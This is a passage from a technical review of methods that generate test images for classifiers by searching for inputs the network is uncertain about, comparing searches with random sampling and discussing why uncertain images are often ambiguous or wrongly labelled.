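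Byun and colleagues added $o_2$ because a search for uncertainty alone could reach codes that are very unlikely under the prior, from which the decoder may produce unrealistic images. $o_2$ is largest when all elements of $u$ are zero. Each of its $\kappa$ terms then equals 1, so the maximum is 32 for the digit and clothing generators, not 1 as the paper states. A typical random code scores about 18.5, because the average of $e^{-u_i^2}$ under a standard normal distribution is $1/\sqrt{3}$. Moving such a code to the centre adds 13.5, while uncertainty can add at most 0.82, so with equal weights the search would mostly move to the centre.

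They chose the weights by experiment so that both terms were "equally optimized", which may have corrected for the difference in scale. The balance between uncertainty and realism still depends on those weights, and anyone who implements the formula assuming that both terms peak at 1 will get a very different search. A separate paper, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020), defines a plausibility score that does peak at 1. It multiplies the terms instead of adding them and takes the $\kappa$-th root. The paper uses this score to flag unfamiliar runway images while an aircraft taxis.

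The centre is also an odd target for the search, because random codes rarely fall near it in 32 dimensions. They lie about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ from it, and fewer than one in 10,000 is closer than 3. The decoder was therefore rarely trained on codes from near the centre, though it may still produce good images there. Byun and colleagues explained the penalty with a two-dimensional example, where most codes do lie near the centre and the prior's density falls from about 0.06 at (1, 1) to 0.00002 at (3, 3).

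*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) points out that most of a latent space goes unused in training. Splitting each of 32 dimensions at zero gives $2^{32}$ regions, or about 70,000 for every image in the MNIST training set. A code can be likely under the prior and still have no training image near it.

*Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) tested whether staying close to the prior keeps a search's outputs realistic. One experiment searched a latent space for arithmetic expressions that approximate a target formula. Without any safeguard, 77% of the outputs were valid expressions. Rejecting codes that were unlikely under the prior gave 76%, while rejecting codes for which the decoder's uncertainty, measured with dropout, was high gave 98%. Another experiment searched for molecules with a desired chemical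 property. There, staying close to the prior raised the share of the top ten molecules that passed quality filters from 1% to 82%, but kept the search from finding the best ones.

Plausibility under the prior is therefore an unreliable safeguard. Byun and colleagues might have done better to limit the decoder's uncertainty, so that the search looked for images on which the classifier is uncertain but the decoder is not.

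### Results for digits and clothing

The digit classifier was 99.15% accurate on validation images and the clothing classifier 92.71%. After each method had produced 1,000 disagreements, Byun and colleagues checked them by eye and discarded those with unrealistic images or wrong labels. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Task and method | Images generated | Computing time | Valid errors among 1,000 disagreements | Disagreements per 100 images | Valid errors per minute of computing |
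|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 | 30.1 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 | 0.33 | 116 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 | 27.6 | 23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 | 8.2 | 99 |

On MNIST, the search's images produced a disagreement 90 times as often as random ones, so uncertainty and disagreement are related in this latent space. But the search took about 0.32 seconds per image, compared with 0.0011 seconds for random sampling. In the time the search took to find its 310 valid errors, random sampling at the same rate would have found about 2,070.

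The search also raised the rate of false disagreements more than the rate of valid errors. On MNIST, valid errors rose 42-fold, from 0.22% of random images to 9.3% of images found by the search, and false disagreements rose 185-fold, from 0.11% to 20.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, valid errors rose 2.6-fold and false disagreements 4.9-fold.

Random sampling has its own weakness because it mostly produces easy images. The digit classifier's predictions matched the labels for 99.67% of the sampled images, which is higher than its accuracy on real validation images. Byun and Rayadurgam report the same run and describe the rejected images as mislabelled or too confusing even for people.

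### Checking time and the cost of each run

A person needed 1.7 seconds to check each digit and 2.0 seconds for each item of clothing, or about half an hour per 1,000 disagreements. Checking took longer than the computing in every case, so the comparison has to include it.

| Task and method | Computing per valid error | Checking per valid error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3.5 s | 5.5 s | 8.9 s |
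| MNIST, random | 0.5 s | 2.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 2.6 s | 3.7 s | 6.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 0.6 s | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |

Checking narrows the gap on MNIST from nearly sevenfold to threefold, but random sampling still does better because the search also wastes more of the checker's time on false disagreements. This would be true even if the tester had unlimited computing.

Byun and colleagues concluded that random sampling was "much more effective and efficient than searching", at least with this fitness function. In a workshop summary, they write that they applied search to find faults effectively, but they don't mention that random sampling did better.

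The search would take less time per valid error than random sampling if images were quick to score but slow to test. Suppose a tester computes uncertainty with a fast copy of the classifier, then has to run each returned image through a slow simulation of the whole system. On MNIST, the search sends 3,324 images to the simulation, compared with 300,256 for random sampling. With checking time included, the search is faster per valid error once the simulation takes more than about 13 milliseconds per image. On Fashion-MNIST, where random sampling finds errors more often, the simulation would have to take more than a quarter of a second per image.

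If the classifier is slow, however, the number of runs matters, because the search has to run it for every dropout score. On MNIST, random sampling uses about 453 classifier runs per valid error, while the search returns about 11 images per valid error. The search therefore saves runs only if it uses fewer than 42 per returned image. A single dropout score with 50 runs exceeds that limit before the swarm has moved. On Fashion-MNIST, the limit is below three runs per image.

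Rarer errors would also favour the search. If random sampling produced a disagreement only once in 3,700 digit images instead of once in 300, and nothing else changed, the two methods would take equally long per valid error. In practice, the search would probably also have fewer valid errors to find with a classifier that accurate.

### Why a good ranking signal can be a bad target

A year earlier, Byun and colleagues had found that the same uncertainty score ranked errors on real digits well. It does worse in a search partly because a generator can produce any number of bad images, while a test set contains only a few.

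Suppose a test set contains 100 misclassified digits and 10 unreadable scrawls, and all 110 have higher uncertainty than everything else. A tester who labels the top 110 images finds all 100 errors, even if the scrawls rank highest. But suppose a generator can produce unlimited images of both kinds, and the scrawls have slightly higher uncertainty. A search that maximises uncertainty will then return only scrawls. This is a realistic concern because $o_1$ is much higher for a ten-way tie than for a two-way tie.

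People labelled the test images, but a generated image is labelled with the class the generator was set to produce. If the image looks like something between a 4 and a 9, that ambiguity makes both the classifier uncertain and the label doubtful, so selecting for uncertainty also selects for wrong labels.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so someone who picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed by some of them. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation leads to cases outside the range where the correlation held, and weaker optimisation may give no warning of this. Ranking a test set is weak optimisation because the highest score available is that of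 some real image, whereas a swarm moving through a latent space has no such limit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the same effect in language models. It studies reward models, which are networks trained to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Optimising answers for a high predicted score shifts them away from the reward model's training data, and the predictions become less accurate. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

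*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that whether optimising an imperfect measure is harmful depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. It gives an example of over-optimisation in which this gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme gaps are rare but not negligible. Unreadable images are similar. One in 900 random digit images was a false disagreement, so they hardly affected random sampling, but the search found them at a rate of one in five.

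Earlier attempts to generate uncertain images ran into the same trouble. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to train a digit classifier by asking people about images an algorithm had constructed. A typical image was a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people gave very inconsistent answers.

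The problem persisted with better generators. In *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, Zhu and Bento (2017) searched the latent space of a generative adversarial network for images close to a classifier's decision boundary, for people to label as training data. The labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses, which are easier to tell apart. On MNIST, accuracy began to fall after about 100 generated images, possibly because many of them were similar. But on digits from a different collection, a classifier trained on 350 images was more accurate than one trained on all 11,000 real ones. Images near a decision boundary can evidently help with training even when they make poor tests.

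### A later version without the classifier under test

In the doctoral thesis *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, Byun (2022) wanted tests that would work for many classifiers. Byun therefore trained an extra classifier on the generator's codes or internal features and searched for codes on which that classifier, rather than the one under test, was uncertain. The search can score a code without producing the full image or running the classifier under test.

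Byun generated 1,000 digits with each of three methods and ran four classifiers on them:

- Random sampling from a conditional generator gave 4 to 7 disagreements per classifier. Of the 19 in total, 17 were false.
- A search with a conditional generator gave 0 to 2 disagreements per classifier, fewer than random sampling.
- A search with an unconditional generator, which has no class input, gave 651 to 673 disagreements per classifier, of which about 78% were false. The extra classifier had to assign the labels here, and it did so for the images it was least certain about. Only 327 of the 1,000 images were valid and had the right label.

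The unconditional search looks much better after a person has checked the images. Byun removed 168 of the 1,000 images, mostly because they were too confusing to label, and corrected the labels of the rest. The four classifiers then misclassified 16% to 21% of the remaining 832, compared with at most 1% of ordinary validation images. The uncertainty score therefore led to about 130 to 175 real errors per classifier, far more than 1,000 real digits would give, but someone had to inspect every image to identify them.

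The figures for the conditional search are inconsistent. Byun counts 106 wrong labels among its 994 valid images. All four classifiers matched at least 998 of the 1,000 original labels, so each must have matched at least 104 wrong labels and should have failed on those images once the labels were corrected. Yet the thesis reports accuracies of 99.9% to 100% on the corrected set. In one sentence, the chapter also swaps the two searches and calls the conditional one effective, which neither the tables nor the discussion supports.

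Byun suspects that accurate classifiers fail mainly near the boundaries between classes, where any label is doubtful. That would explain why the methods that found more failures also produced less realistic images and less accurate labels. For a conditional generator, Byun suggests sampling at random, running the classifier under test on every image and keeping the images where its prediction differs from the label given to the generator. This method performed best in 2020, although Byun calls for more research on it.

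### Limits of the 2020 comparison

Byun and colleagues tested one classifier per task. Their search differed from random sampling in several ways, so its poor result could be due to the dropout score, the plausibility term, the weights or the swarm. They did not try softmax entropy, which needs only a single run of the classifier, or the label-based margin, although the conditional generator supplies the label that the margin requires. The results are evidence against this search, but they don't show whether one that needs less computation or targets misclassified inputs better would beat random sampling.

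The comparison also covers only greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Byun and colleagues also trained generators for CIFAR-10 and for runway images, but neither reliably produced realistic images. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images were so blurry that the objects were not always recognisable, and the runway images lost fine texture. Errors on such images might be due more to the generator's flaws than to the classifier's.

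Newer generators have partly removed this obstacle. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network with a richer latent space, and steers it with the classifier's predictions. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tests generators of this type on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It compares two methods. One mixes latent codes and uses binary search to look for class boundaries, and the other draws random codes from a restricted range. The mixing method found more faults, and its images were more varied and more often valid. A guided method can therefore beat a random one, but the mixing method does not maximise dropout uncertainty.

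## Other experiments that steer input generation by uncertainty

Several other experiments have generated images by changing pixels, latent codes or simulator settings, using uncertainty to guide the search. In most of them, uncertainty led the search towards the boundary between two classes, where correct predictions are also common. A search for high uncertainty would miss some errors because the model makes them confidently.

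### Why adversarial images look uncertain

Zhang and colleagues first measured how well uncertainty separates adversarial images from correctly classified ones. They used four networks: LeNet-5 for MNIST digits, NIN and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and MobileNet for ImageNet photographs. For each network, they took 9,000 correctly classified test images and altered each one with four standard attacks. The table gives the range of AUROC across the attacks, with the altered images counted as errors.

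| Score | Three smaller networks | MobileNet (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two margin, one run | 0.99–1.00 | 0.79–1.00 |
| VRO | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77–0.88 |
| VR | 0.86–0.96 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.83–0.92 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Mutual information | 0.82–0.92 | 0.67–0.72 |

The near-perfect result for the margin is mostly due to attacks that lower the probability of the correct class in small steps and stop just past the decision boundary, where the margin is necessarily small. On the three smaller networks, the average margin was at least 0.945 for the original images and at most 0.19 for the altered ones. On ImageNet, the images from one attack had an average margin of 0.415, and the AUROC of the margin fell to 0.79.

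Test generators that make random changes approach the boundary less gradually, and a single change can lower the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.10. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tools, and the average margin of the errors they produced was between 0.38 and 0.66, depending on the tool and the network. The AUROC figures don't cover those errors. They also exclude ordinary errors, because the comparison left out every test image that the network misclassified before any attack.

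VRO did better than the other dropout scores because it compares the dropout runs with the model's ordinary prediction. On ResNet-20, about 85% of the dropout runs predicted a class other than the wrong one the attack had produced. An attack tuned to one set of weights often fails once dropout changes them.

However, VRO can also be high because the dropout runs are inaccurate. On a correctly classified digit, every vote against the ordinary prediction is wrong. LeNet-5 had an average VRO of 0.31 on these digits, so its dropout runs were wrong almost a third of the time, although its ordinary run classified the same digits with an average margin of 0.99. For this network, a high VRO may depend more on the effect of dropout than on the image.

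### KuK and the search for confident errors

Most of the adversarial images had a low margin and a high VRO, and most of the correctly classified images had the opposite. Zhang and colleagues built a genetic algorithm called *KuK* to look for images that break this pattern. It runs a separate search for each of these targets:

- Confident errors, with a margin above 0.7 and a VRO below 0.4.
- Correct but uncertain predictions, with a margin below 0.3 and a VRO above 0.6.
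- Images with a high margin and a high VRO, whether or not the prediction is correct.
- Images with a low margin and a low VRO, whether or not the prediction is correct.

*KuK* starts from a correctly classified seed image and adds random noise to make 100 variants. In each of up to 50 rounds, it selects parents with high fitness, exchanges pixels between them and adds more noise. A limit on how much any pixel can change is supposed to keep the image recognisable.

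Confident errors are hard to reach in one step, because the search has to lower the classifier's confidence in the right class before it can raise its confidence in a wrong one. The fitness function therefore changes as the search proceeds. Let $m(x)$ be the top-two margin, let $E(x)$ be 1 if the prediction differs from the seed's label and 0 otherwise, and let $[m(x) > 0.7]$ be 1 if the margin is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The search raises

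$$F(x) = \begin{cases} -m(x) & \text{if the population contains no errors} \\ E(x) + m(x) & \text{if it contains errors but no margin above 0.7} \\ E(x) + [m(x) > 0.7] - \text{VRO}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first line, the search looks for high uncertainty, which moves the population to the boundary. Once the population contains an error, the search raises the margin again, and $E(x)$ rewards images for staying on the wrong side. The last line makes the dropout runs agree with the wrong prediction. Uncertainty alone could not guide the last two stages because it is equally low for confident errors and confident correct predictions.

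The last line doesn't always rank errors first. A misclassified image with a margin of 0.8 and a VRO of 0.5 scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 0.95 for a confident correct prediction with a VRO of 0.05. But if the misclassified image has a margin of 0.6, it scores only 0.5 and ranks below the correct prediction.

Zhang and colleagues ran each search from 200 seeds per network. The table shows how many seeds led to an image of each kind.

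| Network | Confident errors | Correct but uncertain | High margin, high VRO: errors / correct | Low margin, low VRO: errors / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 1 | 172 | 46 / 130 | 18 / 124 |
| NIN | 165 | 58 | 184 / 10 | 22 / 176 |
| ResNet-20 | 93 | 67 | 181 / 11 | 32 / 168 |
| MobileNet | 74 | 152 | 11 / 70 | 5 / 83 |

On NIN, *KuK* found a confident error from 165 of the 200 seeds, or 83%. The average margin of these errors was 0.98, and about three quarters of the dropout runs predicted the same wrong class. *KuK* also found a correct but uncertain image from between 29% and 86% of the seeds. Such images would score highly in a search for uncertainty without exposing any error.

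The threshold may partly explain why there was only one confident error on LeNet-5. An error counts as confident only if its VRO is below 0.4, and this network's VRO already averaged 0.31 on ordinary digits that it classified correctly.

Dropout can reveal some errors that look confident in a single run, but its reliability varied by network. On NIN and ResNet-20, about 95% of the images with conflicting scores (a high margin and a high VRO) were errors, so dropout helped identify errors that the margin alone would have missed. On the other two networks, LeNet-5 and MobileNet, most such images were classified correctly, so the high VRO was usually a false alarm.

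These counts show that such images exist, but not how often a product would encounter them, since *KuK* was built to find them. Zhang and colleagues also did not run a random search for comparison. Each search can score about 5,000 images. They used 50 dropout runs per image for MNIST, so a search there takes up to 250,000 classifier runs, and up to twice as many for the other datasets.

The labels are also uncertain, because *KuK* gives every altered image the label of its seed, and Zhang and colleagues don't report having people check them. They limit pixel changes to 0.3, which is 30% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change that large can alter what a photograph appears to show. Existing error detectors and defences did worse on *KuK*'s images than on ordinary images and those produced by standard attacks.

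### Measuring dropout uncertainty near a class change

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) searched for images near a boundary between classes without using dropout, and only afterwards measured how uncertain the classifier was about them.

Their genetic algorithm varies the latent code of a test image. Variants that the classifier still assigns to the original class get the worst possible fitness. The rest get better fitness the closer they are to the original image, so the search ends with an image that has only just changed class.

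For each of 10,000 such images, Kang and colleagues ran the classifier repeatedly with dropout, computed the standard deviation of each class's probability across the runs, and summed these deviations. If half the runs give one class all the probability and the other half do the same for another class, the sum is about 1. The average sum was 0.746 for the generated digits and 0.137 for ordinary MNIST test images. On a second dataset, the averages were 0.785 and 0.020, respectively. The paper's table labels this dataset CIFAR-10, but the text describes experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

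Images near a class boundary have high dropout uncertainty, which helps explain why a search for high uncertainty ends up there, but it doesn't show that the images found are misclassified. Kang and colleagues wanted images that would be unclear even to people, and their example could be read as a 4 or a 9.

The comparison also does not control for the generator. The ordinary test images were real, while the others had passed through the decoder, which may blur them. Running the test images through the autoencoder without a search would have shown how much uncertainty the decoder adds by itself.

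Kang and colleagues counted how often the search could turn one class into another, such as 0 into 1, and then retrained the classifier with more and more of the 0 and 1 labels mixed up. The search's success rate rose steadily as more labels were mixed up, while the error rate on the ordinary test set barely changed until the mixing was severe. The success rate can therefore reveal a training problem even if many of the images are ambiguous, because it doesn't depend on the label of any single image.

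### Adding uncertainty to an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack usually changes pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, which depends on the correct label. *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) replaced the loss with the variance of the dropout runs, and also tried combining the two. The table shows how often each version changed a correct prediction within a fixed limit on pixel changes.

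| Dataset | Loss only | Dropout uncertainty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.6% | 75.7% | 85.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.9% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 85.6% | 90.0% |

Dropout uncertainty did nearly as well as the loss on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Fashion-MNIST, although it doesn't use the label. This is the best evidence among these experiments that raising a classifier's dropout uncertainty can lead to errors. People labeled the starting images, and the small limits on pixel changes, especially for CIFAR-10, make those labels more likely to hold for the altered images.

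The improvement from combining the two signals is harder to interpret because larger steps may account for part of it. The combined version adds both changes in each round, so a pixel can change up to twice as much per round as with one signal, though the overall limit is the same.

Tuna and colleagues also tried raising uncertainty until the prediction changed and then lowering it, to produce a more confident error. The success rate fell to 65.1% on MNIST, 71.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 81.1% on CIFAR-10. They explain that uncertainty can peak beyond the decision boundary, so an image that has crossed the boundary but not the peak may return to its original class when uncertainty is lowered. *KuK* discourages such returns by including the label in its fitness function.

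### Dropout variance as a fitness signal for Mars images

The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 latent-space search gave a similarly poor result. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) tested a network that labels every pixel of a Mars landscape as soil, sand, bedrock or rock. Their tool, *ORBIT*, varies a simulated rover's position and orientation, and a generative adversarial network turns the simulator's output into a realistic picture.

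*ORBIT* is for simulators that can't supply correct labels, so its fitness can't measure errors directly. Attaoui and Pastore compared four substitutes:

- Flipping: run the network on the picture and its mirror image, and compare the two predictions.
- Noise: add random noise to the picture and compare the predictions before and after.
- Surprise: measure how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training images.
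- Dropout: run the network five times with dropout and average the variance over all pixels.

Every version also rewarded images for differing from those already found. The researchers compared these versions with a search guided by the correct labels, which their simulator could supply, and with randomly generated images.

They measured errors by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divided the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to the class by the number that belong to the class in either the prediction or the correct labelling. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes. A perfect score is 1, so a successful search finds images with low values. The last two columns show the results on real Mars images after Attaoui and Pastore retrained the network with the generated images.

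| Fitness | Median mIoU, generated images | Lowest 5%, generated images | Median mIoU after retraining | Lowest 5% after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Correct labels | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Random images | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

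Dropout was hardly better than random generation. A dropout-guided image had a lower mIoU than a random one about 53% of the time. Attaoui and Pastore write that all four versions did significantly better than random, but for dropout this is true only in the statistical sense. Before retraining, the network's median mIoU on real test images was 0.44, which was lower than its median on the images that the dropout search produced.

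Attaoui and Pastore suggest that flipping works better because when the predictions for a picture and its mirror image differ, at least one of them must be wrong. The ordinary prediction can be correct even when the variance between dropout runs is high.

Averaging the variance over all pixels may also hide errors. Suppose a picture has 990 pixels of soil and 10 of rock, and the network labels them all as soil. The IoU is 0.99 for soil and 0 for rock, so mIoU is about 0.5. Even if the dropout runs disagree completely about the rock, those 10 pixels hardly affect a variance averaged over 1,000.

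The published formula is also a problem, because it sets the dropout fitness equal to the variance and the search minimises fitness. A program that followed the formula literally would look for images with low uncertainty. Attaoui and Pastore treat lower fitness as higher uncertainty when they discuss the results, so their program presumably reverses the scale. If it doesn't, the result is not evidence against dropout as a fitness signal.

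Retraining on the dropout images raised the lowest 5% of results on real images to 0.20, compared with 0.11 for random images and 0.17 for extra training without generated images. Images from the other guided searches had almost the same effect, which may come from the reward for variety that all the searches share.

### Diffusion models guided towards uncertain images

A classifier can guide a diffusion model as it generates an image. After each denoising step, the program shifts the unfinished image slightly in a direction that improves a score computed from the classifier's output. If that score is the classifier's uncertainty, the model produces images the classifier is uncertain about, without a population or repeated rounds of selection.

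Wei, Zhang and colleagues used this method in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) to study differences between people. In one version, they chose two digits, such as 3 and 7, and steered each image until the classifier gave both about the same probability. In another, they used two classifiers and steered each image towards a 3 for one and a 7 for the other. They then asked people which digit they saw. The answers varied substantially for more than half of the 19,943 images.

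However, the classifiers' uncertainty did not match people's uncertainty image by image. For one network, the rank correlation between the entropy of its output and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network on some of those answers. The first correlation may be low partly because of how they chose the images. If they steered most images to about the same level of uncertainty, there was little variation left to correlate. Even so, before that training, a tester could not have used the network's entropy to tell which of the images people would find ambiguous.

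Guiding generation by entropy can also make the label less reliable. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes a method that rewards both the probability of the requested class and the entropy of the classifier's output. The entropy term doesn't depend on which class was requested, so it can push the image away from that class.

This matters less when the aim is to produce training data. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), a classifier trains on 130,000 generated images until its validation accuracy stops improving. A diffusion model then generates more images for which the classifier's predictions have high entropy. To reduce computation, the program estimates this entropy during generation from a rough prediction of the finished image. Validation accuracy rose again after each round.

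### BayesWarp and the uncertainty of a surrogate

Some methods that their designers call uncertainty-aware don't use the tested classifier's uncertainty. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, June 2026) introduced *BayesWarp*, which uses the uncertainty of a second model. This surrogate learns during the search to predict how a change to the image will affect the fitness.

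*BayesWarp* first estimates which parts of an image most influence the prediction and changes only those. It lays a coarse grid over them and adjusts the brightness of each cell, so each change consists of between one and 16 numbers per colour channel or fewer. The search then tries to raise

$$f = \lambda\,p_t - (1-\lambda)\,p_o, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_o}$$

where $p_o$ is the softmax probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted and $p_t$ is the probability of a chosen target class. Duan and colleagues present $\lambda$ as a weight that gradually shifts the search from suppressing the original class to promoting the target. But substituting it into the formula gives

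$$f = \frac{p_t^2 - p_o^2}{p_t + p_o} = p_t - p_o$$

so the weight cancels out. The fitness is simply the gap between the two probabilities. It is the margin that other search-based tools use, with the sign reversed, the original prediction in place of the label and a fixed rival class.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each possible change $u$, it gives a predicted fitness $\mu(u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(u)$. At each step, *BayesWarp* draws 32 candidate changes and tries the one with the highest value of

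$$a(u) = \mu(u) + \kappa\,\sigma(u)$$

with $\kappa = 1$. Suppose one candidate has a predicted fitness of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has −0.8 and 0.5. Their totals are −0.5 and −0.3, so the search tries the second, although its predicted fitness is lower.

Here, $\sigma$ measures the surrogate model's uncertainty about a change, not the classifier's uncertainty about the resulting image. It is low once the search has tried several similar changes, even if the classifier's output for them is a tie, and it can be high for an untried change that the classifier would handle with complete confidence. Walkinshaw and Fraser's method for ordinary software also used the uncertainty of models fitted to the program's behaviour. With a surrogate, testing a change takes only one ordinary classifier run instead of many dropout runs.

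Duan and colleagues used 100 seeds per network and gave each method 10,000 changes per seed. The table shows the number of failures for one version of *BayesWarp*, rounded to the nearest ten. The rival tools steer input generation by the activity of the network's internal units. In the last column, random choice replaces the surrogate.

| Network | Dataset | *BayesWarp* | Best rival | Random choice |
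|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 3,190 | 1,820 | 160 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 3,830 | 1,650 | 190 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 4,750 | 4,120 | 240 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5,260 | 4,090 | 260 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 5,750 | 4,630 | 290 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 5,600 | 4,390 | 280 |

*BayesWarp* found at least one failure for every seed image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for nearly half of those on MNIST. A failure here means only that the prediction changed from that for the original image, which Duan and colleagues call a violation of stability rather than correctness. An image-comparison network rated 71% of the failing images as very similar to the originals, compared with 32% to 58% for the rival tools.

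The figures in the last column need an explanation before anyone relies on them as evidence that the surrogate makes an enormous difference. On all six networks, the number of failures with random choice is exactly 5% of the number for the full method, to the one decimal place that Duan and colleagues report. Averages from separate random experiments would normally vary more than that.

Even if these results are right, they don't show how much uncertainty contributes. Random choice uses neither the predicted fitness $\mu$ nor the uncertainty $\sigma$, so $\mu$ alone might account for the whole improvement. Setting $\kappa$ to zero would test this, because the search would then use the surrogate's predictions but ignore its uncertainty.

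A search can also compare several models instead of using the tested classifier's own uncertainty. In *DEEPMETIS*, Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of a network normally and others with deliberate faults, such as missing training data. Their search rewards inputs that the normal copies get right and the faulty copies get wrong. Adding these inputs to a test set improved its ability to detect the artificial faults by 63% on average. This search is less likely than a search for high uncertainty to keep an image that confuses every copy, because the normal copies have to classify it correctly.

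## Human checks on whether the input or its label is valid

A classifier's disagreement with a label counts as a mistake only if people recognise the image as part of the task and accept its label. Many search experiments count disagreements without asking anyone to look at the images. When researchers had people check the images, between 4% and 100% of the disagreements were real errors, depending on the generator and the dataset.

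### Four explanations for a disagreement

Suppose a tester asks a generator for a 7 and the classifier predicts 1. People who look at the image may find one of four things:

- A real error: they see a 7, so the classifier is wrong.
- An unrecognisable input: they see no digit at all, so no prediction could be right.
- An input with two defensible labels: some see a 7 and others a 1, so the classifier's answer is as good as the label.
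- A wrong label: they see a 1, so the generator failed and the classifier is right.

If people see a 4, the label and the prediction are both wrong. The tester can then correct the label and keep the image as a misclassified input.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being the correct label. In the notation used earlier, this means $\pi_c(x) > 0$ for at least two classes. Neither a clear 7, which has $\pi_7(x) = 1$, nor an unrecognisable image, which has no correct label, is truly ambiguous. Taken literally, the definition includes an image that one person in a thousand would read differently, so a tester has to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

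An unfamiliar image can still be perfectly clear to people, in which case a disagreement is a real error.

### Why uncertain images are often doubtful ones

The region of truly ambiguous images depends only on the task, while the boundary between two classes depends on the classifier. Weiss and colleagues point out that the boundary and the region need not coincide. If the boundary lies outside the region, the classifier misclassifies the clear images between them, and a search for uncertain images will end up close to real errors. If the boundary runs through the region, the search finds images that people can't classify with confidence either.

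Better training should bring the decision boundary closer to the ambiguous region. If so, a larger share of the images a classifier is uncertain about will be ambiguous when the classifier is more accurate. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) cite their own earlier finding, consistent with this, that generated inputs that make a good system fail are more likely to be invalid than those that make a poor one fail. Unrecognisable images can get even higher uncertainty scores than ambiguous ones, because the classifier may spread its probability over many classes instead of two.

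Wrong labels on clear images have the opposite effect. If someone has labelled an obvious 1 as a 7, a good classifier confidently predicts 1. The image counts as an error but has low uncertainty, so it ends up near the bottom of the ranking. Suppose uncertainty ranks real errors with an AUROC of 0.95, but one in ten of the recorded errors is a typical clear image with the wrong label. Uncertainty can't separate those images from correct predictions, so their AUROC is 0.5 and the measured value is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. Labelling mistakes in a test set can therefore make uncertainty look worse at finding errors than it is, and some apparently confident errors may be correct predictions with wrong labels.

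Ambiguous images are rare in ordinary test sets. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images with the highest softmax entropy (3% of the set) and picked out the 18 that looked most ambiguous. Only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. The other 282 included unrecognisable images and clear ones that the classifier had failed to classify confidently.

Even 18 ambiguous images could still account for a noticeable share of an accurate classifier's errors. The MNIST networks in the *Simple Techniques* replication, for example, misclassified only about 85 of the same 10,000 images.

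### Scores that detect ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues wanted to find out which scores respond to true ambiguity, so they built *AmbiGuess*, a generator of images that would be ambiguous even to a perfectly trained expert. It samples from the latent space of an autoencoder without using the classifier under test. They used it to make ambiguous versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with labels that give a probability for each class.

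Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 supervisors, programs that flag inputs a network is likely to get wrong. They used inputs that were ambiguous, unrecognisable, adversarial, or unlike the training data. The supervisors that detected ambiguity best did worse on the other three kinds, and vice versa. Softmax confidence and other scores that depend on the classifier's boundary did well on ambiguous images, which they take as a sign that such images probably lie close to the boundary.

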